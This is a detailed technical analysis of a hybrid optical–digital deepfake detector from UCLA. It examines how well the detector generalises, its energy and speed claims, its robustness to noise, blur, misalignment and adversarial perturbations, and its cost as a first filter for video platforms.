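An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go. Suppose a detector measures two traces in each video, the border where a pasted face meets the head and an unnatural texture in the skin. The table gives the average strength of each trace. Across videos, the two strengths vary independently around these averages, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

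| | Border trace, a | Texture trace, b |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 0 | 0 |
| Face swaps | 4 | 1 |
| Generated clips | 0 | 3 |

If the developers train on equal numbers of real videos and face swaps, the most accurate score is

s = 4a + b − 8.5,

where a positive score means fake. The border gets four times as much weight as the texture because it differs four times as much between real videos and face swaps. This detector classifies 98% of real videos and 98% of face swaps correctly.

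A typical generated clip has a = 0 and b = 3, so it scores −5.5 and the detector labels it "real". The detector catches only 9% of these clips, and its accuracy on an equal mix of real and generated videos is about 54%, hardly better than guessing. The texture trace is three times as strong in a generated clip as in a face swap, and the detector measures it correctly but gives it too little weight.

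Retraining on generated clips would change the score to b − 1.5, which doesn't depend on the border. The detector wouldn't have to learn a new trace, so a few examples may be enough.

| Share classified correctly | Trained on face swaps | Retrained on generated clips |
|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 98% | 93% |
| Face swaps | 98% | 31% |
| Generated clips | 9% | 93% |

A detector can therefore exceed 90% accuracy after brief retraining even if it failed almost completely beforehand, which is why the missing Veo 3 result matters so much. The UCLA encoder has far more than two features and may well have caught many Veo 3 clips from the start, but the score after retraining can't show that.

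Retraining a detector on one kind of fake can make it worse at catching a kind it learned earlier. For the retrained system in the middle row, Kashani and colleagues report accuracy on Veo 3 clips, but they don't report in the main text how well it still detects the face swaps it learned first. A platform would want one detector that handles both.

Training on both kinds together avoids the forgetting but causes more false alarms. In the example, a detector could call a video fake if the border trace is above 2 or the texture trace is above 1.5. It would catch 98% of face swaps and 93% of generated clips. But it would also flag 9% of real videos, compared with 2% for the original detector, because either trace can now trigger a false alarm. Each further kind of fake adds more false alarms unless the detector finds a trace that several kinds share.

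### Whether the optical design helps

The open-space design doesn't change this, because the optics can't recover a clue that the encoder missed. A digital decoder would have the same problem.

The small encoder may even be a disadvantage. Kashani and colleagues note that larger digital decoders, such as those built on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), could do better across datasets, but they left these out of the comparison because they use much more energy. NVIDIA instead started from large, general-purpose image networks. These networks already detect a wide range of visual features, so a detector built on them may depend less on the traces of any one forgery program.

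The encoder never compares frames, so it also misses some evidence that might remain useful as deepfake software changes. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* compares the faces in different frames of the same video and measures how consistently they look like one person. This check doesn't depend on a particular program's blending or texture. The optics might be able to do something similar because light from different frames overlaps, but no published experiment tests this.

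Updating the open-space version requires only new encoder weights, so it is as easy as updating a purely digital detector. Fixed diffractive layers would make updates harder. If the team trained two layers on DeepSpeak and a new face-swapping program appeared a year later, they could retrain the encoder to work with the old layers, but those layers would still work best with the phase patterns that suited DeepSpeak. The team might have to manufacture new layers to get the full benefit again.

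A better test of generalisation would leave out one generator at a time. The team could train the encoder on face swaps and Veo 3 clips, test it on clips from a third generator without retraining, and then repeat the test with a different generator left out. Running the optical and digital decoders side by side would show whether decoding with light makes any difference. For the open-space version, this test needs more videos but no new hardware.

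## How much energy and time does it save?

The UCLA team estimates that the optical decoder uses 9 to 27 times less energy per video than a digital decoder of similar accuracy. The whole detector uses only about 15–17% less, because nearly all the energy goes into the encoder, which both versions need. These figures are calculated from operation counts and the typical power of commercial components, not measured. Unless noted otherwise, the figures below come from the preprint or are calculated from it.

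### The energy for one video

The team calculate the encoder's energy like this:

2.7 billion operations × 12 frames × 5.5 pJ = 178.2 mJ.

A millijoule (mJ) is a thousandth of a joule, and a picojoule (pJ) is a billionth of a millijoule. The 5.5 pJ is the energy for one 32-bit arithmetic operation on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that can run neural networks. Dividing the card's maximum power of 450 watts by its top speed of about 83 trillion operations a second gives almost the same number. The card rarely reaches top speed when running real networks, so the encoder could use noticeably more energy. It could also use less, because many developers run finished networks with shorter, less precise numbers.

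| Decoder | Decoder alone | Encoder plus decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | 1.38–4.11 mJ | 179.6–182.3 mJ |
| Deep digital | 37.36 mJ | 215.6 mJ |
| Tree-based | 0.007 mJ | 178.2 mJ |

The optical decoder saves 33 to 36 mJ per video compared with the deep digital one. The encoder accounts for 98–99% of the remaining energy use, so even optics that used no power would save only 17.3%. The system would have to check roughly 100 million videos to save one kilowatt-hour, which a typical kettle uses in about half an hour of boiling.

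The tree-based classifier uses the least energy, but it was not much more accurate than guessing. Dumé's report of lower energy use than digital networks "with similar performance" therefore fits the comparison with the deep digital decoder. The claim is correct on the team's figures, although a saving of 15–17% is probably less than most readers would imagine.

### A faster system than the one on the bench

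The optical figure of 1.38–4.11 mJ describes a system that the team did not build. They added up the power of typical components:

| Component | Power |
|---|---|
| SLM, including its drive electronics | 3.6–7 W |
| Laser diode | up to 0.1 W |
| 30 photodetectors | 0.03–0.3 W |
| Total | 3.73–7.40 W |

They then assumed that the SLM shows 120 to 180 patterns a second, citing two displays from the company that made the one on their bench. The lower estimate combines the lowest power with the fastest display, and the higher estimate combines the highest power with the slowest:

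3.73 W / (180 × 15) = 1.38 mJ and 7.40 W / (120 × 15) = 4.11 mJ.

The SLM on the bench shows only 60 patterns a second. At that rate, the same components would use about 4 to 8 mJ per video. The bench also uses a camera, whereas the calculation assumes 30 simple photodetectors. If the camera draws 3 watts, a plausible figure for an industrial camera, it adds 3.3 mJ. The optical decoder would then use three to five times less energy than the deep digital one, and the whole detector would use about 12–14% less.

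Moving to a faster display would take some further engineering. The bench camera collects light for 10 milliseconds, but a pattern lasts only 8.3 milliseconds at 120 Hz and 5.6 at 180 Hz. The detectors would need a shorter exposure, which might require a brighter laser, though the laser draws so little power that doubling it would hardly affect energy use.

The energy per video also depends on how many of the 15 channels are filled. The SLM uses roughly the same power whether it displays 15 tiles or five, so with only five videos per pattern, the optical energy per video would triple to between 4 and 12 mJ.

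Processing more videos at once slightly reduces the optical energy per video. For the 18-video design, the team calculate 1.15–3.43 mJ per video, a saving of less than 1 mJ. But that design uses 16 frames per video instead of 12. If the encoder does the same work on each frame, the four extra frames add about 59 mJ, so the 18-video design would use considerably more energy per video overall.

### Face detection and video decoding

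The energy estimate covers the encoder, the SLM, the laser and the photodetectors. It does not list face detection in each frame separately, and the team do not specify whether the 2.7 billion operations include it. A face-detection network needing one billion operations per frame would add 66 mJ per video, nearly twice the energy the deep digital decoder uses.

There is also no entry for decoding the video file. Compressed video stores most frames as changes from other frames, so to read frame 140, a program may have to decode everything since the last complete frame, perhaps frame 100. If 12 frames are scattered at random over a ten-second clip, the computer may have to decode most of the clip. The time and energy this takes vary a lot with the hardware and the video's resolution.

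Each step uses as much energy with an optical decoder as with a digital one, so the saving stays at 33–36 mJ but becomes a smaller part of the total. If the two steps added 200 mJ per video, for example, the saving would fall from 15–17% to about 8–9%.

### Smaller encoders

Shrinking the encoder saves more energy than replacing the decoder with optics. The team tried smaller encoders that use about 85 mJ and 39 mJ per video, compared with 178.2 mJ for the full encoder. The smallest, which performs roughly 600 million operations per frame, saves 139 mJ, nearly four times as much as the optics can.

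Removing convolutional layers mainly increased false alarms. It lowered specificity by about 10.8 points but barely lowered sensitivity. These figures seem to describe the 85 mJ encoder, because the 39 mJ encoder lost more than two points of sensitivity. If so, the 85 mJ version is about 92–93% accurate and wrongly flags about one real video in seven, compared with about one in 25 for the full encoder.

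The 39 mJ encoder has a sensitivity of 97.45%, so it misses about one fake in 39, while the full system missed about one in 700 on the bench. The team describe the loss of specificity as moderate, but the main text gives no figure for the smallest encoder. Sensitivity alone doesn't show how well a detector works, because one that called every video fake would have a sensitivity of 100%.

A smaller encoder also makes the optical decoder more worthwhile, because the decoder is then a larger part of the total:

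| Encoder | With deep digital decoder | With optical decoder | Saving from the optics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178.2 mJ | 215.6 mJ | 179.6–182.3 mJ | 15–17% |
| 85 mJ | 122.4 mJ | 86.4–89.1 mJ | 27–29% |
| 39.4 mJ | 76.7 mJ | 40.8–43.5 mJ | 43–47% |

The last two rows assume the digital decoder stays the same size. The team matched that decoder to the full system's accuracy, so a smaller one might be enough to match the lower accuracy of a smaller encoder. In that case, the optics would save less than the table shows.

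### What does "around 10 times less energy" compare?

The largest energy claim in the press is that the journal version's two-layer system uses "around 10 times less energy" than the best digital detector. Optics and Photonics News doesn't specify which parts of the two systems the comparison includes.

The claimed tenfold energy saving may cover only the decoders. The preprint's range of 9 to 27 times less energy includes that figure, and the layers themselves draw no power. If the claim covers only the decoders, the whole detector saves far less than it suggests.

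The journal version may instead compare whole detectors. The UCLA system uses about 180 mJ per video in the preprint, so the other detector would have to use about 1,800 mJ, enough for roughly 27 billion operations on each of 12 frames. A detector built on a large image network could plausibly need that many. The preprint left out such detectors because they use so much energy, but the team may have added one for the journal version.

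If so, most of the tenfold saving would come from the small encoder. The team's all-digital version uses 215.6 mJ, less than an eighth of 1,800 mJ. Switching from that version to the optical one would cut energy use by only another 15–17%. The comparison could still be good evidence for the hybrid detector as a product, if the detector is also more accurate, but it would provide very little evidence about the value of using light.

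### How cheap could a digital decoder be?

The optical decoder's advantage also depends on which digital decoder it is compared with. In *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) propose a general test that involves replacing the optics with standard digital modules, finding out which modules match their performance, and stating any energy saving per result against one that does. They looked at 16 recent papers on optical computing and found that none made such a swap while leaving everything else unchanged. Four did so on at least some tasks under a looser standard, which also accepts a digital model that replaces a whole system, provided that system's own digital processing is simple.

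The UCLA team come closer to this standard than most. They replaced the optics with a digital decoder of matching accuracy and calculated the energy per video. But they describe only two replacements, a deep network and a tree. The deep network is accurate enough, but a much smaller network might be too.

At 5.5 pJ per operation, the optical decoder's 1.38–4.11 mJ per video is enough energy for about 250 to 750 million digital operations. The deep digital decoder uses enough for about 6.8 billion. If a digital decoder could do the same task with fewer than 250 million operations, less than a tenth of the encoder's work on a single frame, the optics would save no energy.

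The simplest candidate is a linear readout. It multiplies each of a video's 135,168 phases by a trained weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the sum is the verdict. With one multiplication and one addition per phase, it needs

135,168 × 2 × 5.5 pJ ≈ 1.5 µJ,

or 0.0015 mJ. That is about 900 to 2,800 times less than the optical decoder. Nobody has published its accuracy on this task.

A linear readout would probably do badly with the encoder's existing patterns, because it can't compare phases with one another as interference does. But the team could retrain the encoder together with the readout, just as they trained the existing encoder through the simulated optics. The encoder would no longer need to produce phases that suit a laser beam. This approach would have a good chance of working, because ordinary neural classifiers also end with a weighted sum. If it didn't work, a small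 network with one layer of 64 units would need about 17 million operations, or 0.1 mJ, which is still well below the break-even point.

A simulation of the light, which the team call the digital twin, could also replace the optics, and it is the digital replacement most certain to match them. Its accuracy on Celeb-DF is the simulated 98.12%. By the standard count, simulating one pattern takes about 0.44 billion operations, or about 1.9 billion if the pattern is padded with zeros. That works out to 0.16 to 0.7 mJ per video, so on paper the simulation uses less energy than the optical hardware.

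The team report the opposite, that the physical system uses less energy than its twin. The results differ because their comparison excludes the SLM, which draws about 95% of the optical decoder's power. They leave it out because both versions share the digital encoder. But the twin doesn't need an SLM, since its program can read the phases from memory. Ma and colleagues define an optical module as starting where digital data become light, which would place the SLM inside it.

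The operation count may understate the twin's energy use. Fourier transforms move a lot of data for each calculation, so a real graphics card could use many times more energy on them than 5.5 pJ per operation implies. That might be enough to make the optical system the more efficient of the two again. Measuring the power of both systems as they process the same 15 videos would show which uses less energy. Either way, the twin's low operation count suggests that a digital system could reach this accuracy with far less energy than the 37.36 mJ decoder.

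Each diffractive layer adds Fourier transforms to the simulation, so the simulation uses more energy. With two layers, the same count gives about 0.5 to 2.1 mJ per video, which overlaps the range for the optical hardware. The hardware uses nearly the same energy however many layers it has, so the team are right that its advantage over an exact simulation grows with each layer. But a digital competitor doesn't have to simulate the layers as long as it reaches the same accuracy.

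The UCLA laboratory has a stronger case for optical processing in its work on displays. *Snapshot 3D image projection using a diffractive decoder* argues that extra digital processing before the spatial light modulator cannot replace the trained layers after it, because the final picture has to exist as light in front of a viewer. This argument doesn't apply to the deepfake detector, because a chip can produce the verdict.

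### How many videos a second?

The SLM can show 60 patterns a second, with 15 videos per pattern, which limits the bench to at most 900 videos a second. The team don't present this as a measured speed. The camera may lower the limit to roughly 600, because it is a Basler model rated at about 40 full images a second, though reading only part of the sensor could speed it up.

The optics can keep up this rate only if the encoder does:

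900 videos × 32.4 billion operations ≈ 29 trillion operations a second.

That is about 35% of the RTX 4090's theoretical maximum speed and takes about 160 watts at 5.5 pJ per operation. The optical components would draw another 4 to 7 watts. A 180 Hz display would raise the limit to 2,700 videos a second, but the encoder would then need 87 trillion operations a second, slightly more than the card's theoretical maximum.

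Light takes about three nanoseconds to travel a metre, but this speed hardly matters when each pattern stays on the display for 16.7 milliseconds, about five million times as long. Skalli and Brunner (2026) describe this as a general problem in *The thin line for optical neural networks towards broad practical relevance*. Light could in principle support very high speeds, but an optical network can't produce results faster than electronics supply its input.

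For a single batch, the optical decoder is probably slower than the digital one. At top speed, the graphics card would need about 5.9 milliseconds to encode 15 videos and another 1.2 milliseconds to run the deep digital decoder on them. The optical version saves the 1.2 milliseconds, but showing the pattern and collecting the light takes at least 10 milliseconds, the length of the exposure.

For a steady stream of videos, the delay matters less because the card can encode the next batch while the SLM displays the current one. The card could encode about 2,500 videos a second, or both encode and decode about 2,100. So the optics could raise output by about a fifth at most, and only if the display were fast enough to keep up. At 60 Hz, the SLM would limit the system to 900 videos a second, less than half of what the card could handle by itself. The card's speeds are theoretical maximums. At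 40% of the maximum, the all-digital version would process about 840 videos a second, close to the SLM's limit.

Graphics cards routinely process many images together, so judging 15 videos in one pass is less unusual than it sounds, although Optics and Photonics News lists sequential processing as a limit of digital detectors. The RTX 4090 has more than 16,000 arithmetic units for processing in parallel. The UCLA encoder itself needs such parallel processing to prepare 180 frames for each pattern.

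### The cost of turning numbers into light

The SLM's share of the power fits a wider pattern in optical computing. The light often uses little energy, while the electronics that put data into it and read the results use a lot. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, warns that driving the modulators and converting signals can account for most of a system's energy use.

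Converting digital numbers into voltages can use most of an optical processor's power. *Quantization-aware Photonic Homodyne computing for Accelerated Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Simulation* (2026) describes a processor with four very fast light modulators, each of which needs a converter for this step. The projected total power is about 520 milliwatts with the converters and 8 milliwatts without them, and the laser uses 1 milliwatt. The projected efficiency is about 3 trillion operations a second per watt with the converters and about 200 trillion without them.

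Even the lower efficiency corresponds to 0.33 pJ per operation, about 16 times less than the graphics card's 5.5 pJ. But the 0.33 pJ figure is a projection, and the card's figure is for 32-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than an analogue device's. Ma and colleagues object to per-operation comparisons for this reason and recommend comparing the energy per completed task.

Skalli and Brunner are also wary of energy claims based on single components or very simple set-ups, because these often leave out supporting hardware. They note that when large consortia recently tested complete optical accelerators, the measured efficiency was several orders of magnitude below earlier extrapolations. The UCLA estimate is less prone to this problem because it counts the SLM's electronics and is based on parts that anyone can buy. It still leaves out any cooling, alignment equipment and control electronics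 beyond the SLM's own.

Some of their other objections don't apply to the deepfake detector. Optical chips are usually too small for the large matrices in modern AI, so engineers have to split each calculation into many pieces and convert the data for each one. An SLM with two million pixels takes the whole pattern at once. Analogue devices also lose their advantage when a task needs precision finer than about one part in 10,000, but the detector only has to determine which of two areas is brighter.

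Each pixel does too little computation to justify the energy needed to set it. Dividing the energy for one pattern by its 2,027,520 pixels gives 10 to 30 nanojoules per pixel, enough for roughly 1,900 to 5,500 digital operations. Simulating the light takes only about 220 to 950 operations per pixel, and a linear readout takes two. The optics use less energy than the deep digital decoder because that decoder performs about 50,000 operations per pixel.

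A more efficient modulator would lower the energy per pixel. If an SLM could show 1,000 patterns a second without drawing more power, the optical decoder would use about 0.25 to 0.5 mJ per video. A display with fewer pixels might also be enough, since the encoder probably interpolates many of the phases. The review of photonic computing similarly recommends having the electronics set fewer values and leaving the rest of the work to parts that need little control or hold their settings without power, such as fixed diffractive layers.

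None of these improvements would save more than 17.3% of the detector's energy while the encoder stays the same. Digital chips are also becoming more efficient. If their energy per operation fell by half, the encoder and the digital decoder would both use less energy, and the optical decoder's advantage over the digital one would shrink from 9–27 times to about 5–14 times.

The detector could save much more energy if optics did some of the encoder's work. If trained diffractive layers made up for the accuracy lost with the 39 mJ encoder, the whole detector would use 41–44 mJ per video, about 80% less than the 215.6 mJ of the full digital version. The team's results don't show whether this is possible, because they kept the encoder unchanged when they added diffractive layers in simulation. They could test it, at first using only a computer, by pairing the smallest encoder with zero, one and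 two layers, and with digital decoders of several sizes.

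## Does it hold up against poor video, shifted hardware and deliberate deception?

The accuracy figures so far are for clean test videos, carefully aligned optics and forgers who weren't trying to fool this particular detector. Kashani and colleagues also tested it under worse conditions. It copes well with ordinary JPEG compression and small shifts of its parts, but heavy noise makes it miss more than half of the fakes. Its reported advantage against deliberate deception was found in designs with diffractive layers, which the team have only simulated.

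All the figures below come from the preprint. Optics and Photonics News reports that the journal version's processor can handle "real-world imperfections in video quality" but gives no numbers.

### Noise, blur and compression

The team degraded the test frames with noise, blur or JPEG compression, none of which was in the 15-video system's training data. The results are probably simulated, because the graphs have a single curve for each measure, whereas the team's graphs of the bench tests show simulated and measured values side by side.

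| Distortion | Milder levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | accuracy, sensitivity and specificity above 93% at most quality settings | notable drop below quality 30 |
| Blur | accuracy above 94% when mild, above 78% when moderate | accuracy about 60% |
| Noise | sensitivity above about 95% up to σ = 0.05 | sensitivity below about 50% |

JPEG compression describes each block of eight by eight pixels as a sum of striped patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step, which grows as quality drops. In the usual software, the step for the finest pattern is about 20 at quality 90 and about 165 at quality 30, so a fine pattern with a strength of 60 survives at quality 90 but rounds to zero at quality 30. By quality 10, the average brightness of a block can change only in steps of about 10 out of 255, so a smooth cheek breaks up into visible squares.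 The detector stays accurate until the damage is nearly that obvious, which is a good result.

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so it removes fine texture long before it affects the broad shape of a face. Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of stripes that repeat every p pixels by

exp(−2π²σ²/p²).

Gaussian blur with σ = 1 leaves stripes that repeat every four pixels with 29% of their contrast, and σ = 2 leaves them with less than 1%. Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels still keep 93% at σ = 2. A viewer could still easily recognise the actor, but pores, single hairs and most of the fine traces of a face swap would be gone. That may be why strong blur lowers the detector's accuracy to 60%, ten points better than guessing.

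The σ for noise is the typical size of random changes in brightness, apparently on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A σ of 0.05 is about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps, roughly the grain of a phone video shot in a dim room. Noise makes faint patterns harder to detect but doesn't erase them. In the earlier hidden-grid example, the stripes were 26 times stronger than the grain in the Fourier transform. Adding noise with σ = 0.05 would cut that to about nine times, and σ = 0.2 to 2.5.

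The noise result is the most worrying because it affects sensitivity. When the detector is used as a first filter, the stronger program behind it can clear a real video flagged by mistake, but it never receives a fake that the filter let through. If the filter catches 45% of noisy fakes, the platform can catch at most 45% of them, even with a perfect second program.

Kashani and colleagues conclude that most real-world damage is mild or moderate and that performance is stable in this range. That is fair for compression but generous for blur, where 78% accuracy means 22 errors in 100 videos, about ten times the usual rate.

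The team tested a system that it had not trained on damaged video. Developers commonly add blurred, noisy and compressed copies to the training set, and doing so here would probably help a good deal, though it might slightly reduce accuracy on clean video. The graphs show results only for the hybrid system. A digital decoder behind the same encoder might have done better or worse, so the test provides no evidence that using light helps with poor video.

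### Damage outside the test

Online videos rarely go through JPEG compression alone. Like JPEG, video codecs such as H.264 round off fine patterns, but they also build most frames from pieces of earlier or later ones and smooth the borders between blocks. This could erase a trace of forgery from one frame or spread it to several others. The JPEG result is encouraging, but the test didn't measure how well the detector handles this kind of damage.

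Re-filmed video is probably harder. A phone filming a laptop screen picks up glare, a slight tilt, the screen's colours and sometimes moiré, the wavy bands that appear when two fine grids overlap. If the screen's pixels land 1.1 camera pixels apart, the recording can contain bands that repeat every 11 pixels. The encoder's Fourier branch responds to regular patterns, and it was not trained to ignore moiré. The bands might cause false alarms on real videos or hide traces of forgery in fake ones.

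Several mild distortions together could also reduce the detector's accuracy more than any one of them alone. For example, someone might record a clip in poor light, send it through a messaging app that shrinks and compresses it, and then post a screen recording of the result. A useful test would pass real and fake videos through several popular apps and measure the accuracy after each step.

### Shifted parts and "vaccination"

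The parts of an optical system can shift, a weakness that software lacks. Kashani and colleagues mention heat expansion and mounting errors in data centres as possible causes. They simulated random shifts of the SLM and the sensor in three dimensions.

The ordinary design began to lose accuracy when parts moved sideways by more than 96 micrometres, about the width of a human hair or 12 SLM pixels. A second design kept nearly its full accuracy up to 200 micrometres, or 25 pixels. Movement along the beam mattered far less, changing performance by less than about 0.05% in both designs over a range of 2 millimetres.

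The second design had been through what Ozcan's laboratory calls vaccination, a method it published for diffractive networks in 2020. During training, the program moves the simulated parts by a different random amount each time before it calculates the penalty. It then lowers the average penalty over many shifts,

P(w) = (1/N) Σ p(w, dₙ),

where w stands for the trained values, dₙ is the nth random shift and p is the penalty with the parts in that position.

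Suppose an encoder puts a bright spot 0.1 millimetres wide on the positive detector, with the spot's centre 0.1 millimetres from the detector's edge. This works while the parts stay still, but a shift of 0.15 millimetres towards that edge moves the whole spot off the detector, and a fake may pass as real. Training with shifts of up to 0.2 millimetres penalises such narrow margins, so the encoder learns to put the spot's centre further in, say 0.25 millimetres from the edge, where the whole spot stays on the detector after any of those shifts.

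Heat alone should cause little trouble. Aluminium expands by about 23 micrometres per metre for each degree, so a 40-centimetre base that warms by 10°C grows by about 92 micrometres. Most of that growth is along the beam, where the system can tolerate 2 millimetres.

The tests the team describes covered only shifts, but tilts and rotations could matter more. Tilting the SLM by a tenth of a degree turns the reflected light by twice that angle, which moves it about 175 micrometres sideways after five centimetres. The ordinary design would perform worse, but a vaccinated one might tolerate the change. Rotating the display by one degree about the beam would leave the middle tile in place and move the corner tiles by about 120 micrometres, if the 15 tiles form five columns and three rows. Some channels could then fail while others worked normally.

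In the current bench setup, software could correct many of these errors without vaccination. A technician could display a known test pattern, see where it lands in the camera image and move the detector areas to match. The energy estimate, however, assumes separate photodetectors, which software can't move. Vaccination is therefore more valuable for the cheaper, faster version that the team have not yet built.

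### The deception test

An adversarial attack makes changes to a video, too faint for viewers to notice, so that a detector gives the wrong verdict. Kashani and colleagues simulated ten "black-box" attackers, each with some of the Celeb-DF training videos but no access to the encoder's weights or to a model of the optics. The team tried four strengths of alteration, all almost invisible, and compared the optical designs with the deep digital decoder.

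In simulations, every system became less accurate as the alterations grew stronger. The designs with diffractive layers held up best. Attacks on them succeeded 5–12% less often than attacks on the digital version, and their specificity was 10–25% higher. Against the strongest alterations, the two-layer design also outperformed the open-space design.

The two ranges also allow a rough check on which errors the layers prevented. The team treat lower attack success as higher accuracy. If the test contained equal numbers of real and fake videos, then

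change in sensitivity = 2 × change in accuracy − change in specificity.

If the low ends of the ranges correspond to each other, sensitivity changed by 2 × 5 − 10 = 0 points. If the high ends do, it changed by 2 × 12 − 25 = −1 point. On this reading, the optical designs caught no more of the altered fakes than the digital one did, but they flagged fewer of the altered real videos as fake.

That benefit matters because a malicious user might want a detector to discredit genuine footage. But a forger usually wants a fake to pass, and the advantage in that case seems to be close to zero. The gain in specificity could even come from a better-placed threshold, as most of the gain on DeepSpeak did. Separate figures for altered fakes and altered real videos, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for each design, would settle both points.

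The ten attackers also used the same method, with different random starting points and training videos, so the test measures how much the results of one method vary. Nobody had tailored the alterations to the UCLA system. A detector can resist such changes because it is hard to fool, or merely because it works differently from the system the attacker was targeting. This test is far too limited to support the claim in Optics and Photonics News that the processor's "physical nature makes it inherently resilient to adversarial attacks".

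### Does hidden hardware make the detector safer?

Someone who steals a digital detector's weights can mount a white-box attack, calculating exactly which alterations will change its verdict. Kashani and colleagues argue that an optical decoder is much harder to steal, because even an attacker who has the hardware would need to measure its physical parameters very precisely. They consider this nearly impossible with one or more diffractive layers, whose relief has details about as fine as light can resolve.

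The argument is weak for the lab version. A thief could copy the encoder's weights like any other file, and the optics contain no trained layer to keep secret. The preprint gives the wavelength, the pixel size and the lenses' focal lengths, and the rest can be worked out from standard physics.

The misalignment results weaken the argument further. If the verdicts hardly change when a part moves 2 millimetres along the beam, an attacker's model of the optics can misplace that part by the same distance and still predict most verdicts. The team's own simulation also closely matched the bench results, so software can imitate the optics.

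Adding a trained layer does create something to hide, but its design is also stored in a computer file. The team need that file to simulate the optics whenever they retrain the encoder, so anyone who broke into the machine that held the encoder's training files might find it there too. An attacker who had the device might not need to measure the layers' surface relief either. Light passes through the layers linearly, so in principle an engineer could work out their combined effect by comparing what goes in with what comes out. With two million pixels that would be laborious, but far easier than the "major metrology challenge" of mapping the surface.

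A more basic problem is that secrecy makes a weakness harder to find without removing it. Cryptographers have long assumed that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they rely only on a key that the owner can change. A fixed layer is a poor key by that standard, because replacing it after a leak means manufacturing a new one.

UCLA Samueli describes a physical "key-lock" mechanism in the laboratory's image generator, meant to stop unauthorised people from reconstructing the pictures. This makes sense for a picture, since someone without the right decoder sees nothing useful. It would not protect a deepfake detector in the same way, because a forger wants a particular verdict and has no need to read the light pattern. The platform will run every uploaded video through the genuine optics anyway.

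The team also point out that an intruder who gains control of a digital network's weights can manipulate its output. An intruder can't alter a glass layer over the internet, but one with that much control could change the encoder or the few lines of software that compare the two detectors.

### The best case for the optics

The team's strongest reply is that layers make an attack harder, even if they can't prevent one. A thief who stole only the encoder would lack part of the system, and would have to steal the rest or work it out patiently in a laboratory. Many forgers would give up or choose an easier target. This modest claim is reasonable when K is 1 or more.

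Manufacturing differences could strengthen the detector. No two optical parts come out exactly alike, and other researchers use such differences to identify devices. In *Spectrally encoded diffractive optical unclonable functions using graphene zone plates*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) shone red, green and blue light in set proportions through flat graphene structures that focus light by diffraction. The resulting patterns depend partly on tiny, uncontrolled manufacturing variations. A neural network reduced each pattern to 64 numbers, from which the researchers extracted 16 highly repeatable bits. Bits from different configurations differed almost as much as random ones would.

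If every optical deepfake detector had such a fingerprint, the design file would not describe any device exactly, and an attack developed on one device might fail on another. That would be an advantage over software, where every copy is identical.

But the identity devices in the work by Kim and colleagues rely on small physical differences changing the output, since otherwise the devices could not be told apart. The detector has to give the same verdict despite such differences, or an encoder trained on the ideal design would fail on the real device. Vaccination makes the detector even less sensitive to them. The engineers could get around this by making the layers differ strongly between devices and training a separate encoder for each, but that would multiply the work of every update.

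The team could use simulation to measure how much of the protection comes from secrecy. They already have a digital twin of each design, so they could give a simulated attacker full access to the twins of the versions with zero, one and two layers, and to the deep digital decoder. If the layered designs were still harder to fool, the optics would be responsible. If their lead disappeared, it had depended on what the attacker didn't know.

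## What could it do as a first filter for a video platform?

Kashani and colleagues intend their detector as a first filter, followed by a stronger program, and Optics and Photonics News names online content providers as the likely users. The laboratory tests don't show directly how well this would work, because half of the test videos were fake. The share on a platform is probably much smaller, which would make a flagged video less likely to be fake than it was in the tests.

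### One million uploads

Suppose 1% of a million uploads are fake. At the rates measured on Celeb-DF, the detector catches 9,986 of the 10,000 fakes and misses 14. It also wrongly flags 4.28% of the 990,000 real videos, or about 42,400. Only about one flag in five is correct, even though the detector classifies nearly 96% of all the videos correctly.

| Test that supplied the rates | Share of uploads that are fake | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real videos flagged | Correct flags |
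|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF | 1% | 9,986 | 14 | 42,372 | 1 in 5 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.1% | 999 | 1 | 42,757 | 1 in 44 |
| Veo 3 | 1% | 9,761 | 239 | 79,200 | 1 in 9 |
| Veo 3 | 0.1% | 976 | 24 | 79,920 | 1 in 83 |

The share of flags that are correct is

f·Se / [f·Se + (1 − f)(1 − Sp)],

where f is the share of uploads that are fake, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity. The same rule is easier to use as odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a video is fake by Se/(1 − Sp), which is about 23 at the Celeb-DF rates and 12 at the Veo 3 rates. If 1% of uploads are fake, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 23 to 99. That is a good reason to look again and a poor reason to delete anything.

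An unflagged video is a much safer bet. At the Celeb-DF rates, only one in about 68,000 of the cleared videos would be fake.

These counts are imprecise because the test used just 105 real and 105 fake videos. The confidence intervals range from about 20,000 to 100,000 false flags per million uploads, and up to about 380 missed fakes. The estimates also depend on uploads resembling the test videos, and most uploads are not celebrity interviews.

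### Is the burden of false alarms "minimal"?

The team write that the burden of false positives on the second stage, which they envision as an advanced digital program, "will be minimal". If 1% of videos were fake, 5.2% of all videos would go on to that stage at the Celeb-DF rates and 8.9% at the Veo 3 rates. Rechecking one video in 20 is a small job for a program.

Checking the flagged videos by hand would be a very large job. YouTube reports an average of more than 20 million uploads a day. If 1% were fake, the filter would flag about 1.05 million a day, including some 847,000 real ones. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 35,000 hours, or 4,400 eight-hour shifts, every day. Even if only 0.1% of uploads were fake, reviewers would still have 84% as many videos to check, nearly all of them real.

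A second stage is more useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Running alone on the million uploads, a program that catches 98% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real videos would flag 9,800 fakes and 9,900 real videos, so about half its flags would be wrong. If its mistakes were unrelated to the filter's, running it only on what the filter passes along would flag 9,786 fakes and 424 real videos, and 96% of its flags would be right.

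That improvement depends on the second program classifying the filter's false alarms at least as accurately as other real videos. It may well do worse on them, since a grainy or heavily compressed interview could mislead both programs. If the second program wrongly flagged 10% of them, about 4,200 real videos would still be flagged and only 70% of its flags would be right. It would therefore help if the second program used evidence that the UCLA encoder does not, such as sound or changes between frames.

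### When does a first stage pay?

With a filter, the average cost per video is

c₁ + r·c₂ + f(1 − Se)h.

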